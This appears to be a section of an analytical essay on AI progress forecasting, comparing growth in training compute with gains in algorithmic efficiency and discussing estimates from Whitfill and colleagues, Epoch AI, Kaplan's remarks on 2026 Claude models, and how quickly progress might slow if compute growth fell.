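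The 2024 jump doesn't fit well with the assumption by Whitfill and colleagues that the time horizon grows at a constant rate. By their formula, a 40 percent speedup needs compute to grow 40 percent faster, or about sevenfold a year instead of fourfold. OpenAI's stock of chips grew 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025, an increase of only about 14 percent in the growth rate, measured in doublings per year. A new method can evidently raise the pace for a while without a matching rise in compute, so the formula is more reliable for long averages than for any two-year period.

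Some people who expect AI to automate research still regard compute as the main way to control the speed of AI progress. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies limit the share of compute they spend on making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, their term for runaway AI progress, by a year. In their example, a company starts with 64 percent of its compute in such research. Cutting that share to 15 percent undoes about one year of fourfold compute growth, so their estimate is close to what compute alone would suggest.

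### Kaplan's evidence

In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Some of the 2026 Claude models trained with under 1e26 FLOP had advanced the frontier, and outsiders had typically overestimated the compute used for models in this group. The 1e26 figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to the discussion under backslashN's post. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that more efficient training had let models become more capable with the same compute or less, as reported in 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

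Grok 4 used far more compute than most of the 2026 Claude models, which were often better. A developer could evidently advance the frontier for a year or more without setting a compute record, which weakens any forecast that measures AI progress by the largest training run.

It is weaker evidence against Whitfill and colleagues, whose formula uses total research compute. Anthropic's total compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If experiments produce better algorithms, a company can use more chips to make algorithmic progress while its final runs stay small. Under the formula, a developer that froze the size of its final runs but kept quadrupling its experiment compute each year would keep about half its rate of progress. Anthropic did better than that, though it may not have frozen its runs.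 Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model will take about 1.5e27 FLOP to train, five times his figure for Fable 5.0. Anthropic has delayed that training to January 2027.

### How much algorithms contribute

The share of progress due to algorithms has apparently grown. The table splits growth in effective compute between its two sources, using logarithms so that the shares add up to one.

| Estimate | Growth in training compute | Gain in algorithmic efficiency | Algorithms' share |
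|---|---|---|---|
| Lohn and Musser, image recognition, 2012–2018 | 300,000-fold in all | 25-fold in all | 20% |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2019–2025 | 4 to 5 times a year | 3.5 times a year | About 45% |
| Epoch AI, frontier models | 4 to 5 times a year | 6 times a year | About 55% |

The estimates measure different abilities, so the rise is approximate. Whitfill and colleagues' 95 percent range is 1.9 to 37 times a year. The sixfold figure comes from Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which compares many models' abilities with the compute used to train them.

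These figures also count some gains that depend on compute as algorithmic. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* reports that DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 31 million hours on more powerful chips. It also notes that DeepSeek's most useful innovations work best at large scale. If training runs stopped growing, methods like these would help less.

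Davidson (2026) illustrates this effect with made-up numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model with 1e25 FLOP one year and a better one with 3e25 the next. The better model would have needed 1e26 with the old algorithms, so the new ones look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company trains a model with the new algorithms on only 1e25 FLOP, the old ones would need 2.5e25 to match it, so the gain is 2.5 times. Davidson thinks the real distortion is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

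In 2022, Lohn and Musser predicted that progress would come to rely more on algorithms and on models built for specific uses, but that better algorithms would probably not fully make up for slower compute growth. They reasoned that algorithms were already improving fast and would have to improve much faster still to fill the gap. The shift toward algorithms did happen, but compute was still growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year at the time, so the shift doesn't show whether better algorithms can make up for a slowdown.

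If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, algorithms would have to improve 12-fold a year instead of sixfold to make up the difference, based on Epoch AI's figure. Lohn and Musser expected algorithms to fill part of such a gap. Whitfill and colleagues expect the gap to widen because researchers would also have less compute for experiments, which would slow algorithmic progress. The evidence from Anthropic favors a partial offset, at least while AI assistance keeps raising researchers' output.

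### The lag

A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. Developers need time to learn how to use much larger clusters, including how to avoid failed runs and where to find the data, so they would still be learning to use their newest chips after growth slowed. Algorithms would also keep improving for a while on the same chips. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that if companies added no more compute or staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its pace, partly because companies would learn to use what they had more efficiently.

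Whitfill and colleagues expect algorithmic progress to adjust much faster to a new rate of compute growth, over months or slightly longer during a slowdown. The difference depends on how much a lab gains by running more experiments at once. If doubling the experiments doubles the rate of discovery, their equations imply that progress halves about nine months after compute for experiments stops growing. If doubling them raises the rate by only about a quarter, because many experiments overlap, the halving takes about 2.4 years, in line with the commenter's guess. Whitfill and colleagues did not estimate this gain separately. They also left out the time needed to train and release models, which lengthens the lag in either case.
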